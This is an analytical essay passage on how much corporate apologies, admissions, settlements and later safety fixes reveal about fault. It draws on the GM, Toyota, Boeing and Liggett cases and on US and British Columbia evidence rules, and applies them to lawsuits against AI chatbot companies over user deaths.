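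How much blame an apology accepts also matters. Robbennolt (2003), in *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, asked 145 university employees to imagine that a speeding cyclist had knocked them down and broken their arm, and had then offered to cover their out-of-pocket costs. The cyclist either did not apologize, said only that they were sorry about the injury (which Robbennolt calls a partial apology), or also accepted the blame (a full apology). After a full apology, 73 percent were inclined to take the money, compared with 52 percent after no apology and 35 percent after a partial one. These figures come from only about 63 people, since the rest read versions that also described a legal rule about apologies.

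Later studies did not consistently replicate this result. Robbennolt's second study, with 361 participants, found no significant effect of apologies on settlement, although a full apology again made people think better of the cyclist. When the injury was severe, participants held the cyclist more responsible after a partial apology than after no apology. In later work with more than 550 people, apologies generally lowered the sums that injured people asked for, according to the University of Illinois News Bureau.

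In the first study, participants held the cyclist about equally responsible whether or not the cyclist had accepted the blame. They already knew that the cyclist had been riding too fast and reaching for a water bottle, so they learned nothing new about fault from the confession. The confession improved their opinion of the cyclist's character, but a better opinion of someone's character is not evidence about what caused an injury.

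Most of the AI companies' statements about deaths have been partial apologies in Robbennolt's sense, offering sympathy without accepting blame. Her second study suggests that these could backfire after a severe harm, but it used a story about a cyclist and a broken arm, so the finding may not apply to a company addressing a bereaved family.

The timing of an admission also matters. Lawyers and public relations people call it "stealing thunder" when someone discloses their own bad news before others do. People who confess first come across as more trustworthy and credible than people whom others expose, according to *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, which reports one main experiment and five supplementary ones. The benefit grew when the confession explained why the person had come forward or how they had noticed the wrongdoing.

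Companies do not always benefit from disclosing a problem themselves. *Softening the blow* (2014) found that doing so considerably softened the bad news for some firms but made no difference to firms with a good reputation. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. When it does work, an early admission serves the company's interest as well as the public's, so it is weaker evidence of candor than it seems.

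### How jurors weigh a confession

Mock jury research best measures how far people follow an admission when they have reason to doubt it. In *On the Power of Confession Evidence*, Kassin and Neumann (1997) gave participants summaries of four criminal trials containing a confession, an eyewitness identification, character testimony or none of these. Confessions produced the most convictions. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they raised the number of guilty votes even when participants learned that the defendant had been incoherent and had immediately retracted the confession.

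*The effect of confession evidence on jurors' verdict decisions* (Mindthoff, Ferreira and Meissner, 2024) combined 83 samples with 24,860 participants in all. Compared with no confession, a freely given one raised convictions by 0.70 on a standardized scale where researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. A coerced confession raised them by 0.34, about half as much. Warnings from the judge reduced convictions only when the confession was coerced, as they should. Expert testimony made jurors more skeptical of both good and bad confessions.

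Half may not be too much, since a coerced confession can still be some evidence of guilt, and courts exclude such confessions partly to deter police abuse. It is more worrying that people don't notice the effect on themselves. In one experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, participants read that a detective had displayed his gun during the interrogation. They judged the confession involuntary and said it had not influenced them, yet they convicted more often than people who had read of no confession. In a similar test of 132 experienced judges, a coerced confession also substantially increased guilty verdicts.

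Confessions also distort other evidence. Kassin and colleagues recount an experiment in which participants had been with a woman when she was supposedly stealing money from the next office. Ninety-five percent stood by her alibi after hearing that she had denied the theft, but only 45 percent did after hearing that she had admitted it. Someone who reads a dead user's chats after seeing a headline about a company's admission could be swayed in a similar way. Ambiguous messages may look more damning, and a reader who treats them as independent confirmation is counting the admission twice.

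### Should the public punish admissions?

A serious objection to judging admissions harshly is that if people treat every admission as a confession to killing someone, companies will make fewer of them, and outsiders will learn less about dangerous flaws. The usual reply is that if people go easy on companies that apologize, companies risk little by apologizing and will do it whether or not they have anything to admit.

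Likelihood ratios show that both sides have a point. In the example above, the company admitted 40 percent of real failures and 4 percent of failures that never happened, which gave a ratio of 10. Under heavy punishment, those figures might drop to 2 percent and 0.1 percent. The ratio would double to 20, making the rare admission very convincing, but the company would not admit 98 of every 100 real failures. If apologies instead earned praise, the figures might rise to 80 percent and 40 percent, and the ratio would fall to 2. An outsider who thought there was a 20 percent chance that the failure was real would then raise that estimate to only 33 percent after an apology, compared with 71 percent in the original example.

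Audiences may not give less weight to an apology that carries little legal risk. Robbennolt told some participants that the cyclist's apology could be used in court and others that it could not. Participants rated both kinds about equally sincere, although critics call legally "safe" apologies empty. They did think the apology less likely to be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit if it could be used against the cyclist. If the sincerity result holds more widely, barring apologies from use in court would reduce their value as evidence but leave them just as persuasive.

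Kim and colleagues suggest stronger incentives for honesty, either by trusting people more when they admit fault or by trusting them less when they are caught lying. The second is safer because it doesn't reward empty apologies. Suppose a company loses 100 units of trust when a failure becomes known, whoever reveals it, and another 100 if it is caught hiding the failure. If it admits the failure, it loses 100. If it hides the failure, its expected loss is 200 multiplied by the chance of discovery. The company therefore does better to admit the failure when that chance is above one half. Below one half, it does better to stay silent, unless the penalty for concealment is larger or someone outside the company has access to the logs.

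## How did earlier corporate admissions compare with what investigators found?

General Motors, Toyota, Boeing and the cigarette maker Liggett made admissions about products linked to deaths, and others examined those products closely enough to check the admissions. General Motors counted far fewer deaths than its own compensation fund later accepted. Toyota admitted misleading the public about two mechanical faults. A jury blamed its software, although government engineers had found no defect in it. Boeing admitted deceiving a regulator ten months before it conceded that its aircraft had helped cause a crash. Liggett's admission came more than thirty years after scientists had established the same facts.

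### General Motors' ignition switch

In the early 2000s General Motors (GM) began fitting small cars such as the Saturn Ion and Chevrolet Cobalt with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering and power brakes, and in a crash the airbags might not inflate.

In June 2005, GM admitted to reporters that Cobalt drivers could, in rare cases, cut the engine by bumping the key, but it denied that this was a safety problem. Ten years later, GM accepted as true a statement of facts that prosecutors attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). According to that statement, the staff who reviewed the switch in 2005 do not seem to have realized that it also cut power to the airbags. But ignorance doesn't explain everything, because in 2005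 a manager also kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers so that the car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), would not notice it.

In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer reported that the switch's position appeared to have stopped the airbags from inflating in a crash that killed two teenagers. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same view that April. GM's engineers named the switch as a probable cause of the airbag failures only in 2012, after testing scrapped cars, and the company waited about 20 more months before telling NHTSA in February 2014. According to CNNMoney (2014), a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton in a 2010 crash finally exposed the problem.

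GM linked six deaths to its first recall and, about two weeks later, 13 to an expanded recall, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Expands Defect Recall* (2014). In a statement printed in NBC Washington's *Reuters Report*, GM said it reached 13 by applying engineering criteria to claims against it. It had no information on most of the fatal crashes in the recalled cars.

GM also counted only people whom a working airbag might have saved. In the Wisconsin crash, Amy Rademaker, 15, died in the front passenger seat and Natasha Weigel, 18, died in the back, where there were no airbags. Another CNNMoney (2014) article reported that GM counted Amy but not Natasha. The same rule excluded anyone who died because the car stalled and became hard to steer. Melton allegedly died this way, and she was missing from the list of victims that congressional investigators released.

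### Why the fund counted 124

GM hired Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer who had run the compensation fund for the September 11 attacks, to decide which victims it should pay. GM could not challenge his decisions and set no limit on the total. Feinberg (2014) explained his rules of proof to a Senate subcommittee:

- The crash had to involve one of the listed models.
- No airbag or seatbelt pretensioner (a device that tightens the belt in a crash) could have gone off, since either would show that the power was still on.
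- The switch had to be the "proximate cause" of the death or injury, meaning a cause close enough to the harm for the law to assign responsibility.

Families could use photographs, police reports, repair records or data from the car's recorder as proof. Feinberg told Jacobson (2014), in *GM ignition switch death toll likely to climb above 19 people*, that he asked whether the switch was "substantially likely" to have caused the accident, a more lenient standard than GM's. He accepted claims for back-seat passengers, pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and ignored whether the driver had been drinking, speeding or texting.

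The fund accepted 124 of 473 death claims, according to its final report, which Autoblog (2015) reprinted. In 92 of those 124 cases, the file contained clear evidence of driver fault, such as speeding, drunkenness or an unfastened seatbelt. Driver fault makes it harder to know which of these people a working airbag would have saved, though it doesn't rule out the switch as a cause. The fund did no engineering analysis of whether the switch had failed in a given crash or caused a given death.

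The fund accepted 124 death claims under a deliberately generous test, so that count may exceed the true death toll. It may also be too low, because the fund could pay only those who applied, and it rejected claims from any crash in which an airbag inflated. GM's count of 13 was almost certainly too low. NHTSA's acting head said in 2014 that the real toll was probably higher.

A comparison with other cars gives a rough check on both numbers. For *At Least 74 Deaths With Potential Links To GM's Faulty Switches* (2014), Reuters searched a federal database for single-car frontal crashes from 2003 to 2012 in which no front airbag inflated and someone in a front seat died.

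| Model | Fatal crashes of this kind | Per 100,000 cars sold |
|---|---|---|
| Saturn Ion | 28 | 5.9 |
| Chevrolet Cobalt | 42 | 4.1 |
| Ford Focus | 43 | 2.9 |
| Honda Civic | 39 | 1.6 |
| Toyota Corolla | 24 | 1.0 |

These rates imply that GM sold about 1.5 million Ions and Cobalts. The cars had 70 such crashes, about 27 more than they would have had at the Focus's rate and 55 more than at the Corolla's. Factors other than the switch may explain part of the excess. GM aimed these cars at young, first-time buyers, who tend to crash more, and the cars may have protected people less well in other ways. The search also missed at least five of the 13 deaths GM had acknowledged, one of them because the database wrongly recorded that an airbag had inflated.

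By September 2015, GM had raised its own count to 15 deaths. In the statement of facts it accepted, these were deaths in crashes where the switch "may have caused or contributed to" the failure of an airbag. Prosecutors omitted this qualification in the U.S. Department of Justice press release *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, writing that GM had acknowledged 15 deaths "caused by" the switch. Justifying the stronger wording would require showing that the switch disabled the airbag in each crash and that the airbag would have saved the person's life.

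GM paid $900 million and promised not to contradict the statement of facts, but it could still argue that the switch had not caused a particular crash. It did so successfully in 2016, in the first trial over the switch to reach a verdict. Two plaintiffs said they were injured when the switch in a Saturn Sky slipped and made the car crash on a New Orleans bridge. The jurors found that the car was unreasonably dangerous and that GM had failed to warn about it, according to Reuters' *A U.S. Jury Just Handed GM a Major Win* (2016). They awarded no damages because they thought ice on the road had caused the crash. One juror said the plaintiffs had never proved that the car stalled.

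### Toyota's sudden acceleration

On August 28, 2009, a Lexus sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing the family of four inside. Companies rarely concede specific causation plainly, but Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, later did. It admitted that a dealer had installed a floor mat designed for a larger model and that the mat had trapped the accelerator at full throttle.

In March 2014, Toyota stipulated that an account of its conduct was accurate, as part of an agreement with federal prosecutors that deferred a wire fraud charge in return for $1.2 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, 2014). Most of that account, the *Statement of Facts*, concerns what Toyota told the public after the crash. From the fall of 2009, the company claimed to have "addressed the root cause" of unintended acceleration by recalling eight models. Its engineers had found that the Corolla, which was not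 among the eight, was one of the worst for trapped pedals. Toyota also knew of a second fault, a plastic part that could make the pedal stick partway down. It canceled a planned design change and told staff to put nothing about the cancellation in writing, so that NHTSA would not learn of the problem.

The Associated Press (2014) reported that William Pauley, the judge who approved Toyota's agreement with prosecutors, said the case showed that corporate fraud can kill. The San Diego deaths are a poor example, because the fraud that prosecutors charged began after the crash. His remark better fits Toyota's conduct in 2007, when it withheld the results of an internal investigation from NHTSA and negotiated a recall of 55,000 floor mats, with no changes to the cars. A wider recall might have saved the family killed in San Diego, but Toyota did not concede that.

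Many drivers blamed the electronics instead. In these cars a computer reads the pedal's position and opens the throttle, so a software error could in principle make a car speed up by itself. At Congress's request, NHTSA asked NASA to investigate. NASA's engineers reviewed 280,000 lines of code, examined nine cars whose owners had complained and bombarded vehicles with electromagnetic radiation, according to MPR News' *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011). They found no evidence of an electronic defect.

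IEEE Spectrum noted that Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, then announced that there was no electronic cause, "Period". NASA's engineers had been more careful in their report, warning that the system was too complex for anyone to prove it safe and that the lack of a proven fault did not vindicate it. Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy that has worked for plaintiffs' lawyers, complained that NHTSA made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how the two agencies had reached their conclusions.

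An Oklahoma jury reached a different result in October 2013, five months before Toyota's agreement with prosecutors, when it held the company liable in *Bookout v. Toyota*. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped off a highway exit and crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota blamed driver error. Michael Barr, a software expert whose team had studied Toyota's source code for many months, testified that corrupted memory could shut down a part of the program that controlled the throttle, and that the system's backups might not catch the failure. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages.

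The verdict contradicts LaHood's claim but not NASA's finding, because NASA only failed to find a fault, and Barr's team had longer to look. Barr showed how the software could fail, but he had no record of it failing in Bookout's car, and the jury only had to think it more likely than not that it had. If the jurors were right, Toyota's 2014 admission left out a cause of at least one death, since both faults it described were mechanical.

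### Boeing's 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a bad sensor reading set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. Indonesian investigators reported in 2019 that MCAS had relied on a single sensor and that a repair shop, Lion Air's maintenance staff and the crew had made mistakes.

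Boeing first admitted a crime in January 2021, in a deferred prosecution agreement. It conceded that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need for a new model. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the deception led the group to base its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. The department gave Boeing no credit for voluntary disclosure because the company had not come forward in time. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families (AIN, 2021).

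Boeing did not concede in the agreement that the deception had caused the crashes, and it admitted to a narrower problem than others had found. Prosecutors accepted that the misconduct had not been widespread, whereas investigators for a House of Representatives committee had blamed faulty engineering assumptions, secretive management and weak FAA oversight. Even the admission about the two pilots looked less settled after a Texas jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, in March 2022 of defrauding Boeing's airline customers. That charge was different from deceiving the FAA, and the jury had to apply the criminal standard of proof, so the acquittal does not refute Boeing's admission. But a company can avoid a trial by confessing to what its employees did, with little harm to anyone except those employees.

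In November 2021, in the civil lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition and that this was a proximate cause of the families' losses. It also agreed not to blame the pilots or anyone else. In return, the families gave up punitive damages. The admission matched what investigators had found about MCAS, and it spared Boeing a public trial over what its managers had known.

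Some families then asked the criminal court to recognize the dead as victims of Boeing's crime. The dead qualified only if the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed them, and the Justice Department argued that it had not. In October 2022 Judge Reed O'Connor ruled for the families, in an order linked from the department's case page, *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He reasoned that if the FAA group had known the truth, it would have required more training, the two airlines' pilots would have received it, and they would have known how to respond to MCAS. He concluded that the 346 people would not have died but for the conspiracy.

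O'Connor's conclusion is less certain than the engineering finding that MCAS pushed the planes' noses down, because it depends on what regulators, airlines and pilots would have done. If each of his three steps were 90 percent likely given the ones before, all three together would be about 73 percent likely, which is enough for a civil finding.

Boeing has not been convicted. In 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice decided that the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty to the conspiracy charge. O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, partly because of how the government would choose an independent monitor. The department then agreed not to prosecute in exchange for more than $1.1 billion in payments and investments. O'Connor criticized that agreement too, but dismissed the case in November 2025.

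### Liggett and cigarettes

In March 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major American cigarette companies, acknowledged that smoking causes lung cancer, heart disease and emphysema and that nicotine is addictive. States were suing the industry to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Liggett had only about 2 percent of the market and could not have survived a large defeat, so it settled with 22 states.

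Large British and American studies linked smoking to lung cancer in 1950. In 1964 the US Surgeon General's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and put the average male smoker's risk at nine to ten times a non-smoker's. Liggett cited the Surgeon General in its statement. As evidence of general causation, the admission mostly repeated research that was already public. Each smoker who sued still had to prove that cigarettes had caused their own illness.

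The admission was much more informative about the industry's conduct. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Liggett's, had told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Liggett now contradicted that testimony, said that the industry had marketed cigarettes to minors and agreed to hand over internal documents. Medical studies could not have supplied this evidence. It also became harder for other companies to keep denying the science, and in 1999 Philip Morris, the market leader, acknowledged the medical consensus on its website.

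### The four cases compared

| Company | What it admitted | Under what pressure | What others found | How the admission compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 2005: engines could cut out. 2014: 13 deaths. 2015: it hid the defect | Press reports, a family's lawsuit, a criminal investigation | The fund accepted 124 death claims | Understated the danger and the deaths |
| Toyota | 2014: it misled the public about mats and pedals | A criminal investigation | NASA found no electronic defect; a jury blamed the software | Matched on mats and pedals; may have missed the software |
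| Boeing | January 2021: it deceived the FAA. November 2021: an unsafe aircraft helped cause the Ethiopian crash | A criminal case, then civil lawsuits | MCAS contributed to both crashes; a judge traced the deaths to the fraud | Understated at first, then matched on the aircraft |
| Liggett | 1997: smoking causes cancer | Lawsuits by the states | The Surgeon General's committee had said so in 1964 | Matched, 33 years late |

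These cases can't show how often companies understate the harm they do. They are well known because many people died and because the companies had concealed something. A company that recalls a faulty product promptly and counts the deaths correctly is seldom the subject of a criminal investigation and seldom appears in a comparison like this one. GM's figures therefore don't justify multiplying another company's count by ten.

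These cases show that an admission can be accurate and still leave out most of what matters, and that what a company leaves out often depends on what it was asked. Prosecutors charged Toyota and Boeing with fraud, so both companies described their deceptions in detail and said little about who had died as a result. GM's engineers looked for airbag failures and counted the deaths that involved them. To judge a new admission, a reader therefore needs to know which question the company was answering and who chose it.

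The comparison between these cases and chatbot cases is weaker for causation. Engineers could remove a GM switch from a scrapped car and measure how easily it turned, or recreate a floor mat trapping a Toyota pedal. A chat log records what a chatbot wrote, but no one can rerun the conversation with the person who died to see what a different answer would have changed.

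## What can a court do with an apology, an admission or a later safety fix?

An American jury can usually hear what a company has said about its own product. Judges often stop the jury from hearing that the company later made the product safer or paid to settle. Courts in British Columbia disregard apologies when they decide who was at fault. These exclusions exist mainly to encourage repairs, settlements and apologies, so they don't reliably indicate how strong the excluded evidence is.

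### Why a company's own words count against it

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) exempts statements by the opposing party. For a company, this includes statements by anyone it authorized to speak on the subject, and statements employees made about their own work while they still had the job. A family suing OpenAI in federal court could therefore offer the company's post about long conversations, Sam Altman's letter or an engineer's email about a failed safety test. California's equivalent covers only people the company authorized to speak for it, so the engineer's email would be harder to use in California's state courts.

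The federal rule exempts a party's own statements from the ban on hearsay because of how the adversary system works, and it requires no guarantee that they are trustworthy, according to the drafters' note reproduced by govinfo (2013). *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*, a legal textbook chapter, explains that the usual objection to hearsay is that the speaker can't be cross-examined, and a party has no need to cross-examine itself. The speaker doesn't need firsthand knowledge, and the statement need not have hurt the company when it was made. A jury could therefore hear an executive's remark that the chatbot had probably killed people, even if the executive had never looked at any data.

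A party cannot use this exemption to bring in its own statements, as Indiana University notes, so OpenAI could not rely on it to show jurors a reassuring blog post. But Rule 106 lets a company insist on the rest of a statement when fairness requires it. If a family read out OpenAI's sentence about safeguards degrading, the company could ask for jurors to hear the part about them working best in short exchanges. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended Rule 801, effective December 1, 2026, but changed only the part about witnesses' earlier statements.

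### Statements a company can take back

A company can dispute its own out-of-court statement by calling a witness to say that the writer was misinformed, chose the words badly, or signed only to end a quarrel. *Promoting and Protecting Apologetic Discourse through Law* (Kleefeld, 2017) describes an Australian case in which a defendant named Ferguson had signed an apology admitting that his representatives had wrongly removed goods from an Italian restaurant. He testified that he had signed it on legal advice, to settle a related claim. The judge found the wording too ambiguous to count as an admission of liability and declined to use it.

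A formal stipulation is a concession made in the lawsuit itself, and it is much harder to escape. The other side no longer has to prove the conceded fact, and the company normally cannot offer evidence against it. When Boeing conceded in the Ethiopian Airlines lawsuits that an unsafe aircraft was a proximate cause of the families' losses, the families no longer had to prove that point. A stipulation binds only as far as its terms go, and parties can limit one to a single motion, as the publisher sued in *Rice v. Paladin* did.

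OpenAI could still try to explain away the statements in its posts and letters. An admission in its court filing in the Raine case could have bound it, but in that filing OpenAI denied causing the death.

### What US courts keep out

Rule 408 bars parties from using settlement offers, completed settlements or anything said while negotiating to prove that a disputed claim is valid or how much it is worth. The drafters' notes, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), explain that a company may pay because it wants to end the dispute, not because it expects to lose, and that people would settle less often if their offers could be used as evidence. In criminal cases, however, prosecutors may use what a company said while negotiating with a regulator. Rule 409 similarly protects offers to pay an injured person's medical bills.

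Rule 407 restricts evidence of subsequent remedial measures, the safety changes a company makes after an injury that would have made the injury less likely. The notes to the rule quote Baron Bramwell, an English judge, who in 1869 rejected the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before." The drafters admitted that this argument alone would not justify excluding the evidence, since a repair may still suggest fault. Their main reason was to avoid discouraging companies from making their products safer.

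The rule covers changes in company policy as well as repairs. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. In federal court, the victims' families could not use that change to prove that the old criteria were negligent. A judge could also strike the promised improvements from OpenAI's August 2025 post and still let jurors read the post's description of the flaw.

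Until 1997 Rule 407 mentioned only negligence and "culpable conduct". An amendment that year extended it to product defects and missing warnings, as most federal appeals courts had already done. The amendment also made clear that the rule covers only changes made after the injury at issue. In a suit over a death in 2026, the rule would therefore not cover OpenAI's October 2025 model update, even if that update followed an earlier death.

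The exclusion has exceptions. If a company disputes that a safer design was feasible, the other side can show that the company later adopted one. In *Boeing Airplane Co. v. Brown* (1961), an appeals court approved this use of a later redesign in a suit that blamed a crash on an alternator shaft. A company can prevent this use by conceding that the safer design was possible. It can still let in evidence of the fix by accident, if a witness makes exaggerated claims about the old product and the judge lets the other side use the fix to contradict the witness.

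### *Ault* and later design changes

Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of later safety measures to prove "negligence or culpable conduct" (FindLaw, *California Code, Evidence Code*). It doesn't mention product defects, and a majority of the Supreme Court of California held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co* (1974) that the omission was deliberate.

Darrell Ault was a passenger in an International Harvester Scout when it fell 500 feet into a canyon in November 1964. Neither he nor the driver could remember the accident. The vehicle's aluminum gearbox had broken. Ault argued that metal fatigue had broken it on the road and sent the vehicle out of control. The company argued that the gearbox broke in the fall, and blamed the accident on the driver or a collapsing road. Three years after the accident, International Harvester began making the gearbox from malleable iron.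 The first jury could not agree. At a second trial, Ault's lawyers stressed the switch to iron, and the jury awarded him $700,000.

Justice Mosk, for the majority, relied first on the wording. A manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product even if it took every care, so a plaintiff who uses a design change to prove a defect is not proving negligence or culpable conduct. Mosk also considered incentives. A landowner with one broken stair might leave it unrepaired to avoid creating evidence, but Mosk thought a company that had sold tens of thousands of vehicles would be foolish to leave a defect unfixed, because it would face more lawsuits and bad publicity. In his view, the company would make the improvement anyway, and excluding the evidence would only shield it from liability.

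Justice Clark dissented. He thought selling a defective product was legally culpable. He also pointed out that manufacturers change their products to cut costs or increase sales, and that carmakers make hundreds of changes in a new model. A jury that learns of only one may mistake it for an admission. He didn't think Ault needed the evidence either, since nobody seriously disputed that an iron gearbox was feasible. The main dispute was whether the gearbox had caused the accident.

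Clark was right that the switch was little evidence of causation. It was some evidence that aluminum was a poor choice, but a weak gearbox could still have stayed intact on the road and broken in the fall. Ault's expert witnesses were much more useful on causation. One compared the gearbox with another from an earlier accident and testified that a blow would not have caused either failure.

The decision drew criticism at once. Merritt (1975), in *Ault v. International Harvester Co*, a law review comment named after the case, called it an assault on the exclusionary rule. The textbook chapter *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* reports two further objections. The first is that many manufacturers are small, and one lost lawsuit could ruin them. The second is that a company that expects its repair to be used as evidence has the same reason to delay it whether the claim is for negligence or strict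 liability. Most federal courts had already rejected *Ault* before the 1997 amendment.

The objection about small firms is weak when applied to a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. Clark's point about routine changes applies better to chatbots than to cars, because AI companies update their models several times a year. Jurors would need to know whether an update was a response to a death or would have happened anyway.

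*Ault* also helps only some plaintiffs. If a court decides that a chatbot is not a "product", the strict liability claim fails and section 1151 applies to the remaining claims. Seber and Bulger (2022) warn their fellow plaintiffs' lawyers in *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence* that even in a product case, the judge can exclude evidence of a design change if it is more likely to mislead jurors than to inform them. They add that section 1151 restricts only what a jury hears, so lawyers can still demand a company's documents about a fix and may find something useful in them.

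### Apology laws

Apology laws began after a driver hit and killed the daughter of William Saltonstall, a Massachusetts state senator, while she was riding her bicycle. The driver never apologized. According to Kleefeld, Saltonstall later learned that the driver had wanted to but feared that a court would treat an apology as an admission. In 1986 Massachusetts made expressions of sympathy after an accident inadmissible as proof of liability. Section 1160 of California's Evidence Code similarly protects sympathy offered to an injured person or the family, but not a statement of fault made along with it.

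British Columbia went further with its Apology Act (Queen's Printer, British Columbia, 2006), which protects expressions of regret "whether or not the words or actions admit or imply an admission of fault". A court may not use an apology as evidence of fault or take it into account in deciding liability. The provincial government had concluded that protecting sympathy alone would achieve little, because condolences rarely count as admissions, and might encourage insincere apologies.

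The Act also covers companies, but apologizing doesn't remove liability. In one case Kleefeld describes, a lawyer fell on a colleague at a firm party and apologized repeatedly. The judge disregarded the apologies but still found the lawyer negligent based on the other evidence.

Canadian courts have had more trouble with facts that people mention while apologizing. After a crash in British Columbia, a judge gave no weight to a driver's apology but relied on her remark that she was late for an appointment and unsure of the way. In Alberta, which has almost the same law, a lawyer wrote to apologize for canceling a client's mortgage security by mistake. The judge struck out the apology but kept the facts. Kleefeld objects that the lawyer probably wouldn't have included those facts without expecting the law to protect the whole letter. An Ontario judge did much the same in the case of a woman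 whose guest was hit by a boat propeller while swimming. The judge excluded her expression of remorse, which might have made jurors sympathetic, but allowed her remark that she always told people not to swim behind the dock.

### One death in three courts

Suppose a 15-year-old dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot. The company's chief executive writes to the parents: "We are sorry for your loss. Our crisis alerts were not working that week. That was our fault." A month later, the company adds parental controls. Its lawyers offer $2 million to settle. The parents refuse and sue, claiming that the chatbot was a defective product and that the company was negligent.

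| Could the parents use it to prove liability? | California state court | US federal court | British Columbia court |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We are sorry for your loss" | Probably not | Probably | No |
| "Our crisis alerts were not working that week" | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |
| "That was our fault" | Yes | Yes | No |
| The parental controls | Yes, for the defect claim | Only if the company opens the door | Perhaps, for a limited purpose |
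| The $2 million offer | No | No | No |

The first California answer is uncertain because section 1160 applies to accidents, and lawyers could dispute whether a suicide counts as one. Federal evidence law has no special rule for apologies, though a judge can exclude one that would unfairly sway the jury. A federal judge could admit the parental controls as evidence if the company claimed, for instance, that nobody could have built them earlier.

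British Columbia's treatment of later safety fixes is harder to predict. Kleefeld reports a case in which a town had moved a stop sign after an accident. The court admitted the move as evidence of how visible the sign had been, but not as direct proof of negligence.

Causation remains undecided in all three courts. In the letter, the company concedes that the alerts were broken and that it was to blame for that. The parents must still show that working alerts would probably have saved their child.

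The parties in the Tumbler Ridge cases disagree about which court should hear them. The victims' lawyers sued in US federal court in California. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September 2026 asking for the cases to go to British Columbia instead. The company argued that the cases raise questions about the province's police, schools, mental health care and gun rules, and that the witnesses and records are there.

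None of those reasons concerns the Apology Act, but a move could change what the families can do with Altman's letter. In a US federal court, they could probably offer it as OpenAI's own statement. In British Columbia, the Act's wording suggests that they could not use it to prove fault, though this is an inference from the statute and not a ruling. Altman put the fact and the apology in one sentence, so a judge would struggle to keep one and strike the other. The families might lose little if they could not use the letter, since OpenAI's letter to Canada's AI minister and its internal records can show that the company banned the account and did not call the police.

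### Settlements without an admission

In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, settled claims that it had harmed young users. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas separately, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). It also accepted limits on teenagers' daily and late-night use. The consent judgment states that Meta denies the allegations and that the agreement is not an admission of liability or wrongdoing, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

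The drafters of Rule 408 accepted that a payment's meaning depends on its size relative to the claim. An outsider might take Meta's settlement of up to $17.1 billion as a confession, but the states had sought around $200 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta Reaches $17B Settlement With States Over Teen Social Media Addiction* (2026), so Meta agreed to pay at most about 9 percent of the claim. The maximum is also about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, which was $201 billion according to Newsday (2026). About $5 billion of the settlement depends on whether rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept similar terms.

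A simple model shows why the amount reveals so little. Leaving aside the cost of changing its product, a company saves money by settling for $S$ when

$$S < pL + C,$$

where $p$ is its chance of losing, $L$ is what it would then have to pay and $C$ is the cost of continuing the trial, including bad publicity. If Meta expected a defeat to cost the full $200 billion and ignored $C$, paying $17.1 billion made sense at any chance of losing above 9 percent. If it expected to pay only $40 billion, the figure rises to 43 percent. If it also expected $10 billion of damage from the rest of the trial, the figure falls to 18 percent. Outsiders don't know which of these is closest to Meta's own estimate.

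The timing of Meta's settlement is another clue, since it came less than ten days into a trial that was due to last through October. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, as saying that "devastating evidence" had pushed the company to settle. He may be right, but a company that thinks its product is safe can still fear how jurors will react to embarrassing documents.

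At most, the settlement suggests that Meta preferred the deal to continuing the trial. The states were suing under consumer protection and child privacy laws, so even if Meta had admitted every claim, that would not have shown that Instagram caused a particular teenager's death. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue. Rule 408 prevents those plaintiffs from using the payment to prove their claims in federal court. The settlements by Character.AI and Google in January 2026 are even less informative because their terms are not public, so outsiders cannot compare the payments with the claims.

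The product changes are better evidence than the money of which protections are possible. Experts told Bansal and Hendrix that other platforms will now find it harder to argue that they cannot adopt stricter protections. California's exclusion doesn't cover safety measures taken by someone other than the defendant, according to Seber and Bulger, so a plaintiff suing YouTube there could try to use Meta's changes as evidence.

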